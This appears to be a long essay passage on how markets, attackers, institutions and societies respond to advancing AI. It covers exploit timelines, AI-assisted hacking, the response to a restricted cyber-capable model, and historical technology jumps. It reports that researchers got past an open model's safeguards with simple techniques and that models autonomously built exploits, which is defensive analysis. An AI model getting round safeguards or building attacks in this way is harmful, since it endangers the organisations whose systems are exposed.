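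There is little sign yet that AI traders add to m. The forced sellers in November 2026 were funds that follow fixed formulas, some simple enough to work out by hand, and Morgan Stanley could estimate their sales from the day's price changes. A learning agent has no published formula, and its owner may not know what it will do after a 10 per cent fall. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI in finance and lacked comparable data. Without such data, they can't estimate how much AI traders add to m, and they may have to wait for a crash to measure it well.

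## How attackers adapt to AI

Attackers are the hardest case for a smooth-change assumption because, unlike investors who sell shares after a model release, they are deliberately trying to make defences fail. A fraudster or hacker searches for one input that gets past a defence, so the defence's average performance on past attacks is a poor guide to whether that search will succeed.

### A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks

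Suppose a company's filter stops 99 per cent of known attacks, and each new variant an attacker tries has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n variants works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each variant of an attack independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works after 100 tests and a 95 per cent chance after 300. If each test costs £1, a working variant costs £100 on average.

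The attacker then shares or sells the new variant. If the company faces 10,000 attacks a day and half of them switch to it, about 5,050 get through instead of 100. The filter now stops just under half of all attacks, even though it is unchanged and would still stop 99 per cent of the old ones. In strategic classification, independent errors smooth the total response, but they don't here because everyone can copy the one attacker who succeeded.

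Suppose the company improves the filter so that only one variant in 1,000 gets through. The search now costs £1,000, which deters an attacker who would make £500 from a working variant but not one who would make £5,000. In general, searching pays if

value of a working variant > cost of a test / chance that a test succeeds

If AI gradually makes testing cheaper, the attackers who stand to gain £500 all return once a test costs less than 50p. The total number of attacks rises smoothly only if attackers differ widely in how much they stand to gain.

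Once the company blocks the variant, the search starts again. If a search takes S days and the company's correction time is T days, the filter has a known hole for this share of the time:

T / (S + T)

An attacker who runs 20 tests a day needs five days on average to find a hole. If the company also takes five days to fix it, the attacker has an open hole half the time. With an AI agent that runs 1,000 tests a day, the attacker needs only a tenth of a day, and the share rises to 98 per cent. If the company also becomes fifty times faster, the share returns to half. If only the company had the faster tool, the share would be 2 per cent. So even if AI eventually helps both sides equally, the side that gets it first can have a large advantage until the other gets it too.

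Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer tests. Companies can also make testing harder, for instance by limiting how many attempts each account can make.

### Two decades of spam

The contest between attackers and defenders can stay gradual for a long time, as it has with spam. In the early 2000s, email filters learned which words were typical of spam. Spammers misspelled the words, padded their messages with ordinary text and put the sales pitch in images, and filter designers dealt with each trick in turn. Spam made up over 80 per cent of email around 2009 and roughly half by the early 2020s.

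Defenders caused the sharpest sudden change. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately and took months to recover.

The filter game suggests why spam rarely jumped in the other direction. A message that reaches one inbox is worth very little, and a large email provider can update its filter for all its users within hours of the first complaints. In the experience of Tax and colleagues, card fraud also changes mostly gradually, even though retailers learn of it late. Most organisations' software is less well protected than email or card payments, because a fix doesn't protect an organisation until that organisation installs it.

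### Flaws, exploits and repairs

An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. The table shows several data series on how fast attackers and defenders move. The monthly exploitation rates are averages over each period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from a fix to first exploitation | 63 days in 2018 | −1 day in 2024, −7 in 2025 | Long decline |
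| Median time before victims detect an intruder | 146 days in 2015 | 14 days in 2025 | Long decline, slight recent rise |
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | Doubled in seven months |
| Flaws exploited per month | 10.6 in 2025 | 17.6 in January–August 2026 | Up by two-thirds |
| High-risk flaws exploited per month | 2.3 in 2025 | 9.4 in January–August 2026 | Up fourfold |
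| Security fixes to Firefox per month | About 30 before April 2026 | 423 in April 2026 | Jump |

The first row comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means exploitation begins, on average, before a fix is available. Most of the decline had happened by 2024, well before any AI model could build sophisticated exploits unaided, so AI can't have been the main cause. The detection times come from SecurityWeek. They improved greatly over the decade but worsened a little after 2023.

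The three middle rows use data from Google's threat researchers, as summarised in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month. The remaining exploited flaws, which attackers first used after a fix or public notice, rose from under 3 a month to more than 6. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to study fixes and announcements.

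The fourfold rise in high-risk cases looks most like a jump, though two averages aren't enough to tell whether it happened in one month or over twenty. Exploitation was also already growing quickly. The security company Rapid7 (2026), which uses a different definition, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

The Firefox figure, from CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, is a clear jump with a known cause. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had gained early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was giving only to selected defenders. Mozilla's engineers credit both more capable models and their own better techniques for directing them in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

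Repair is much slower elsewhere. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to fix other flaws. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over two years, so they don't show whether patching has since sped up. Attackers are usually much faster. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that they took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws in Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026.

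Faster attackers make the most difference to people whose software used to be patched before an exploit was ready. If a browser maker updates its users every week, they are safe from an exploit that takes ten days to build, but exposed for five days if it takes two. A company that patches after 87 days is affected less, because cutting the time to build an exploit from three days to one only increases its exposure from 84 days to 86.

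Weekly security updates may no longer reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws they fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 of computing. The whole project cost over $100,000, most of it for preparation and early trials. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

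### How much of this is AI?

Townsend reports that investigators saw signs of AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. That is probably an undercount, because investigators can see what an intruder did but often not how the intruder prepared. Even so, the figure does not support the idea that AI had taken over most attacks by then.

Known AI-assisted attacks vary widely in quality. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which the attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of operations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The criminals planned to use it widely, but mistakes in their code probably hindered them, and the maker of the targeted software issued a fix.

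### The RSA records

The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of a public key. Researchers test this by trying to factor numbers from a published list of challenges. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

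How large a leap was this? For a number N, the work required by the best published method grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, 862 bits takes about 2.6 times as much work as 829 bits, and 896 bits takes about 6.7 times as much. If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two and a half years, the budget that covered 829 bits in 2020 would have covered 862 bits by mid-2023 and 896 bits by late 2026. On that assumption, the 862-bit record came three years late and the 896-bit record came roughly on schedule.

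The jump happened mainly because the work took less human effort. The mathematics was old, and anyone willing to spend months rewriting specialist software for new chips could already have done the calculations. Agents could now do much of that rewriting, so a gradual improvement in their programming ability reduced the work enough for someone to try a neglected project. A record also changes only when somebody beats it, so it rises in steps even if the underlying ability rises smoothly. This had happened without AI agents too, when the record stayed at 768 bits for ten years, then rose to 795 bits in December 2019 and 829 bits less than three months later.

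The long pause was misleading for anyone relying on an old key, because it showed only that nobody had publicly tried. By the same formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, and Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of chips. The 2048-bit keys now in common use would take about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit key.

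Effort and ability are just as hard to separate in tests of hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. Among models released since 2024, the task length at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled every 5.7 months, a fast but steady trend. When the testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger computing budget to retry the tasks it had failed, its figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An attacker with more money can get the same kind of gain at any time, without waiting for a new model.

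Other tests do show jumps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for models to attack. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. Such a jump doesn't require a leap in the underlying skill. If an attack needs 30 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 74 per cent.

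### When anyone can download the model

In October 2026, Barry compared open and closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, an open-weight (downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for two slightly older open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different models and tests, so the small difference between them isn't evidence that the gap widened again.

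If downloadable models keep trailing closed ones by the same lag, they should be able to break into networks like AISI's hardest one some time in the spring or early summer of 2027. That gives defenders an approximate date to prepare for, but its usefulness depends on how fast organisations act. If they kept fixing flaws at the rate implied by a median of 87 days, 38 per cent of today's known flaws would remain after four months and 21 per cent after six and a half. AISI also warns that the lag it measured can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will match the unusually large advances that closed ones made in April 2026.

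GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

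The lag is an average over many months, but access changes on a single day. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security firms early access. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run the model. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model, because copies remain on private machines. The only remedy then is to repair the software that the model could attack.

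Use may spread more slowly than access. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written that there was little public evidence of greater harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A few weeks later, a rush of critical flaws was disclosed, which some people called "Black October". *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used one of these flaws, PHP2Shell, to reach password data at a European government body, and that there were signs they had used AI agents. Lambert still mostly thinks that open models bring "an acceleration" of cyberattacks and not a step change, but admits to being nervous about it. The October events don't settle the question, because the burst of disclosures may partly reflect defenders finding more flaws, and Lambert doesn't trace the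 attacks to GLM-5.3.

### Which side has gained

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals avoid extra work and still earn enough from flaws that are several years old. That would explain why a new capability can sit unused for months. But Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. In the filter game's terms, the cost of a test would then have fallen below the cutoff for many people at once.

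Some of the attacks people feared have been slow to appear. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws known to have been found by AI. Language models can write fraudulent email fluently, but the share of intrusions investigated by Mandiant that began with such email fell from 22 per cent in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Moody's knew of no criminal or state campaign on the scale of the break-ins AI agents carried out during developers' own tests.

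AI has helped defenders most in finding flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in important software, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla can write a fix and send it to its users within days, but most organisations depend on someone else's fix and then take months to install it. In the meantime, attackers can use the published fix to work out where the flaw is. Markovic reports that after an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups were doing so within a week.

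The rise in exploited flaws during 2026 suggests that attackers have gained an advantage over organisations that patch slowly, while losing ground to the makers of well-funded software. It doesn't show how much damage followed, because one exploited flaw may affect a single office or many banks. A better measure would compare losses at fast and slow patchers before and after each open-weight release. If losses rose within weeks of a release only at the slow patchers, that would be good evidence that the release caused the jump and that faster patching could have prevented it.

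## How governments and other institutions react to AI

Security fixes, release restrictions and new laws all depend on an institution deciding to act. Political scientists have found that institutions tend to change very little for years and then change a lot at once. In the early 1990s Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

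Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace the pattern partly to limited attention. A government handles thousands of issues at once by leaving each to a small community of specialists, who bargain and make small adjustments. Its top institutions (in the United States, Congress and the president) take up only a few issues at a time. An issue usually reaches them when outsiders start to see it differently, as when Americans began to associate nuclear power with danger instead of progress. These outsiders mostly want change, and they often overwhelm the specialists. The new laws and agencies remain after attention shifts to other issues.

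Small changes in a problem can produce large changes in policy when press, congressional, and public attention reinforce one another. American crime policy is an example. In the late 1960s, crime was rising, and press coverage of it, congressional hearings on it, and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

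The other reason rules change in jumps is that changing them takes a lot of work. Suppose the pressure to change a rule grows by one unit a year, but a ministry finds consulting, drafting and winning a vote worthwhile only for a change of at least five units. It does nothing for four years, then makes the whole change in the fifth. The rule changes by an average of one unit a year, the same rate as the pressure, but people relying on it at the end of the fourth year have a rule that is four units behind.

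### Testing the theory on budgets

If a government responded in proportion to many independent signals, its yearly changes should form a bell curve, as sums of many small influences usually do. Limited attention and cumbersome procedures should produce a tall peak of tiny changes, fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would have, and fat tails of very large ones. Researchers test this by pooling yearly percentage changes across many budget categories and comparing the distribution with a bell curve. Their usual measure is L-kurtosis, which is about 0.123 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with fat tails.

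Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the peaked, fat-tailed shape in a range of Western democracies. It appeared in presidential and parliamentary systems, and in local as well as national budgets, though local budgets had milder bursts. They also made a stronger claim, that the frequency of a change of size x follows a power law:

f(x) ∝ x^(−α)

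Under a power law with α = 3, changes of at least twice a given size are a quarter as common, however large that size is. Under a bell curve, changes of more than four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than changes of more than two, and changes of more than eight are about 50 billion times rarer than changes of more than four. An official who assumed a bell curve would therefore dismiss as impossible some budget changes that are only uncommon under a power law.

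The power law is doubtful. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested it on three series of 204 spending changes, one each for overall, domestic and defence spending. The data did not rule it out, but three other curves fitted about as well. Only 48 to 69 observations in each series were large enough to count as the tail, too few to tell the curves apart. The curves differ most for changes larger than any recorded, so the budget data can't be used to tell how often to expect an extreme burst.

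L-kurtosis also gives false alarms. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach drew samples from a bell curve and found that, with about 50 observations, L-kurtosis came out more than 0.05 too high nearly 15 per cent of the time. They prefer the Gini coefficient, which is normally used to measure income inequality and here measures how unevenly change is spread across years. It is 0 if the amount of change is the same every year and close to 1 if all the change in a long record happens in a single year. For the ministry that acts once in five years, it is 0.8.

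A deeper objection is that fat tails in policy may come from the problems a government faces rather than from how it responds. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* points out that fat tails are evidence of a disproportionate response only if the problems themselves follow a bell curve, which requires their variance to stay constant over time. Suppose a government always responds in exact proportion to its problems, which change by a random amount each year. The standard deviation of that change is 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth. The ordinary kurtosis of the government's policy changes would then be about 16.5, compared with 3 for a bell curve, so its responses would look disproportionate even though they were not.

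Comparing stages of the policy process helps to show whether bursts of policy change come only from turbulent outside events or also from friction inside governments. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction increases at later stages of the policy cycle in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. The same outside events reach every stage, so those events alone would not obviously make later stages more prone to bursts. The evidence therefore favours some friction inside governments, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular burst that friction explains.

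Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019) found in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* that economic crises make bursts of policy change rarer but more extreme in areas that have little to do with the economy. A recession could similarly keep AI off a government's agenda for years and make the eventual reaction larger.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated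 tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The plan was for defenders to find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models.

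#### Two weeks of meetings

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks that same day. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they called the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Many bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event, which made a quick meeting easier. Anthropic had also told officials about the model before announcing it to the public, so part of the government's response came before the announcement.

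The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with heads of banks and insurers. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Mythos dominated their discussions instead. Officials have limited attention, and this time it went to AI rather than to other subjects that were still just as serious.

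Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the British financial industry was "prepared" for such models. The industry was judging itself, 15 days after the announcement, and it is hard to know how much testing supported its conclusion. When S&P Global (2026) asked in May whether any British bank had access to the model, the Bank of England declined to comment. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May.

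#### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to check it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised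 four false alarms.

Seven months is a large lead for a software company, but it also means that a model with these abilities would have appeared by about November anyway if the trend had continued. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to another notable jump in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The February jump had not put AI at the top of the finance ministers' agenda, so attention did not rise in step with capability. Punctuated equilibrium theory would predict this pattern. Officials may instead have responded sensibly to new information, since a company that refuses to sell its best product sends a costly signal that it believes its own warning.

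Some bankers saw the model as part of a gradual trend. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told investors that it was an "entirely predictable evolution", and JPMorgan's finance chief described it as part of a continuum the bank had long been dealing with. Institutions that had prepared might need to change little, even after a sudden rise in official attention.

#### What lasted

Anthropic widened access to the model in steps. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By October, Anthropic had made this a standing programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

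Banks reported changes in practice, though most were plans or reviews. The Dutch bank ING told S&P Global that it was working with suppliers that had the model and reviewing how to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. UBS expected to have to invest a lot. Neither bank gave figures showing whether fixes became faster.

New rules are rarer. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in April that no governance framework existed for such models. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said one would be hard to time because early rules may miss their target or distort the technology, while late ones may come after control is lost.

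The restricted period lasted 63 days from the first announcement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Only a week earlier, the company had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days. At that rate, about 60 per cent of the flaws known on 7 April would still have been unpatched on 9 June.

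The American government then acted far more abruptly than it had in April. According to Anthropic, it issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a model released alongside it. Officials didn't need a new law, because export controls already existed. By October, Anthropic was again offering a model of this class, a successor called Mythos 5.1, through its programme for security professionals. The episode suggests that friction slows governments much more when they make new rules than when they use powers they already have.

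### Institutions that receive too much

An institution can also react suddenly because of overload. Suppose an office can review μ submissions a week on average and receives λ. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks

If an office can process 100 submissions a week and receives 90, each submission takes an average of 0.7 days, including waiting time. At 99 a week, the average rises to a week. At 101, the backlog grows for as long as submissions keep arriving at that rate. An increase of 10 per cent over two years could go almost unnoticed until the last month, and then the office would have to hire, automate, or stop accepting submissions.

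At the end of January 2026, the curl project ended its bug bounty, a scheme that had paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. But as AI-written reports multiplied, the share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025. Maintainers had to read at least twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. The project still receives reports, but ending payment removed the financial incentive to send plausible false ones.

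Publishers and funders have set similar limits. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and some 700 legitimate ones that month, and reopened in March. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that some scientists had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. From September 2025 it accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher.

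Students adopted AI faster than examiners adapted to it. In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, the share of undergraduates who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which has about half a million students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. Cheating grew over several years until the association could no longer keep up with the methods, and it decided to end remote exams for nearly all candidates at once in March 2026, with exceptions only for exceptional cases.

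These reactions were mostly sensible corrections, but they changed the environment for everybody else. For example, if a developer had measured how often a model helped people cheat in remote exams, the result would describe a kind of exam that the accountants no longer set.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

AI developers gather training data with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it doesn't want. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the restrictions over time on 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets.

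Website restrictions on AI crawlers rose sharply after mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google published names that sites could list in their robots.txt files to refuse the companies' AI crawlers. Within a year, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text in C4, one of the largest collections of web text, and 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which are harder for a program to read, restricted 45 per cent of C4.

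Earlier models led site owners to change the data available to later ones, which is an example of a distribution map. The loss is also selective, as in bank lending, because news sites and other frequently updated sources were more likely to close off their data. A model trained only on what remained would learn from older and less carefully edited web data, and a test set from the same sources could hide the difference.

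One company can change the rules on AI crawlers for many websites at once. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its network. Site owners could still allow the crawlers, but most people keep default settings.

These percentages overstate the practical effect. A robots.txt file is only a request, which some crawlers ignore, and developers can use old copies, buy licences or generate text with other models. The restrictions show that the supply of data responds quickly to AI, but they don't show that this response made any particular model less safe.

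### A vote on one day, and bills that wait

Opposition to data centres in the United States grew town by town, over electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Much of it became binding at once on 3 November 2026, when voters decided 41 local measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that nearly all of them went against data centres. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

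The change was abrupt partly because the votes took place on a fixed date. A gradual shift in opinion therefore changed the rules all at once, as can happen when software contracts all end on 31 December. AI shares fell sharply within two days, even though the measures applied only in particular places and developers can often build elsewhere. The votes were more about the burdens of living near a data centre than about how AI models behave, so a safety team watching for reactions to its model could easily have missed them.

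By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but Congress had enacted none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compares the proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

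| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it on 4 December, they would have begun in June 2028. The length of hacking task that the best models can complete has recently doubled every 5.7 months, and at that rate it would grow about ninefold over those 18 months. The trend may not last that long, but it shows how a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

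Congress may still act on the pending bills. Having a bill already drafted makes a sudden burst of lawmaking easier, because supporters have a text ready when an accident or scandal brings attention. Delay is not always a mistake, given Bailey's point about early rules. But it makes it hard for developers to predict when a federal law will pass or what it will say, and the three proposals range from no binding standards to approval before release.

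### When a safety argument counts on institutions

Suppose a developer argues that a release is safe because regulators would restrict the model if it caused harm. The harm would cost £1 million a day until they did. Regulators would act in 10 days if they were paying attention, and in 500 if they were busy with something else. If the two cases are equally likely, the average delay is 255 days, which is far from the delay in either case. The loss would be either £10 million or £500 million.

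The April meetings would be a poor basis for estimating this correction time, because officials held them when attention to AI was highest. They also show only how quickly officials can gather, not how quickly banks can repair their systems. The next warning might come during a war or a banking crisis, or concern a danger that no company has announced in advance.

A sudden reaction can also defeat the argument. A hospital group that relied on Mythos 5 to check its software would have lost that protection when the government suspended access, perhaps with only half the flaws fixed. A developer that used the model to monitor other AI systems would have had to switch to something it had tested less. In both cases, an order meant to reduce danger would have removed a safeguard while attackers could still use the tools they already had.

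A developer can check whether a release would be acceptable if no institution acted for two years, and also if a government cut off the model tomorrow. If it would be acceptable in both cases, the release doesn't depend on a forecast of official behaviour. If it would be acceptable only when officials tighten the rules a little each year, it depends on regular moderate changes, which are less common in budget records than a bell curve would predict.

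## How quickly societies responded to earlier technologies

People who expect society to adapt gradually to AI often compare it to electricity, which took about forty years to transform factories. Those who expect a more abrupt response point to nuclear weapons, which changed military planning within three years. The two comparisons partly concern different kinds of change. Technical performance is what the best version of a technology can do, adoption is how many people use it and how much, and the wider response is how economies and states change because of the technology or because they expect it.

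Adoption does not always jump when a technology's performance does. In August 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delivery time for a short message from more than a week to less than a day. The cable failed within weeks, and merchants had no lasting service until 1866.

### How often technical performance jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers chose inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for further suggestions. They then looked for a measure with enough historical data and worked out how many years early each advance came.

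Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted every discontinuity above ten years and called those above 100 years "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

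Grace and other researchers found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Grace (2020) attributes those 14 to ten events, since one invention can move several trends.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. That figure is inflated because the researchers went looking for jumps. If only 5 per cent of all technological trends contained such a jump, and researchers were ten times as likely to pick a trend that did, about 34 per cent of their sample would contain one. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends, though it may have missed jumps in trends it followed for only part of their history.

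The result also depends on what one measures.

| Development | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | Cost-effectiveness of explosives | None clear |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Tonnage, against an exponential trend | About 400 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Tonnage, against a hyperbolic trend | 11 to 13 |
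| Whitney's cotton gin | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| Penicillin | American deaths from syphilis | None above 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | None above 10 |

Thirteen of 16 trends in single features of a product, such as the height of a building, had at least one discontinuity, compared with two of six trends in how well a product did its main job. The samples are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that engineers can improve one feature by accepting worse results in other respects. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was an unusually large ship but a commercial failure.

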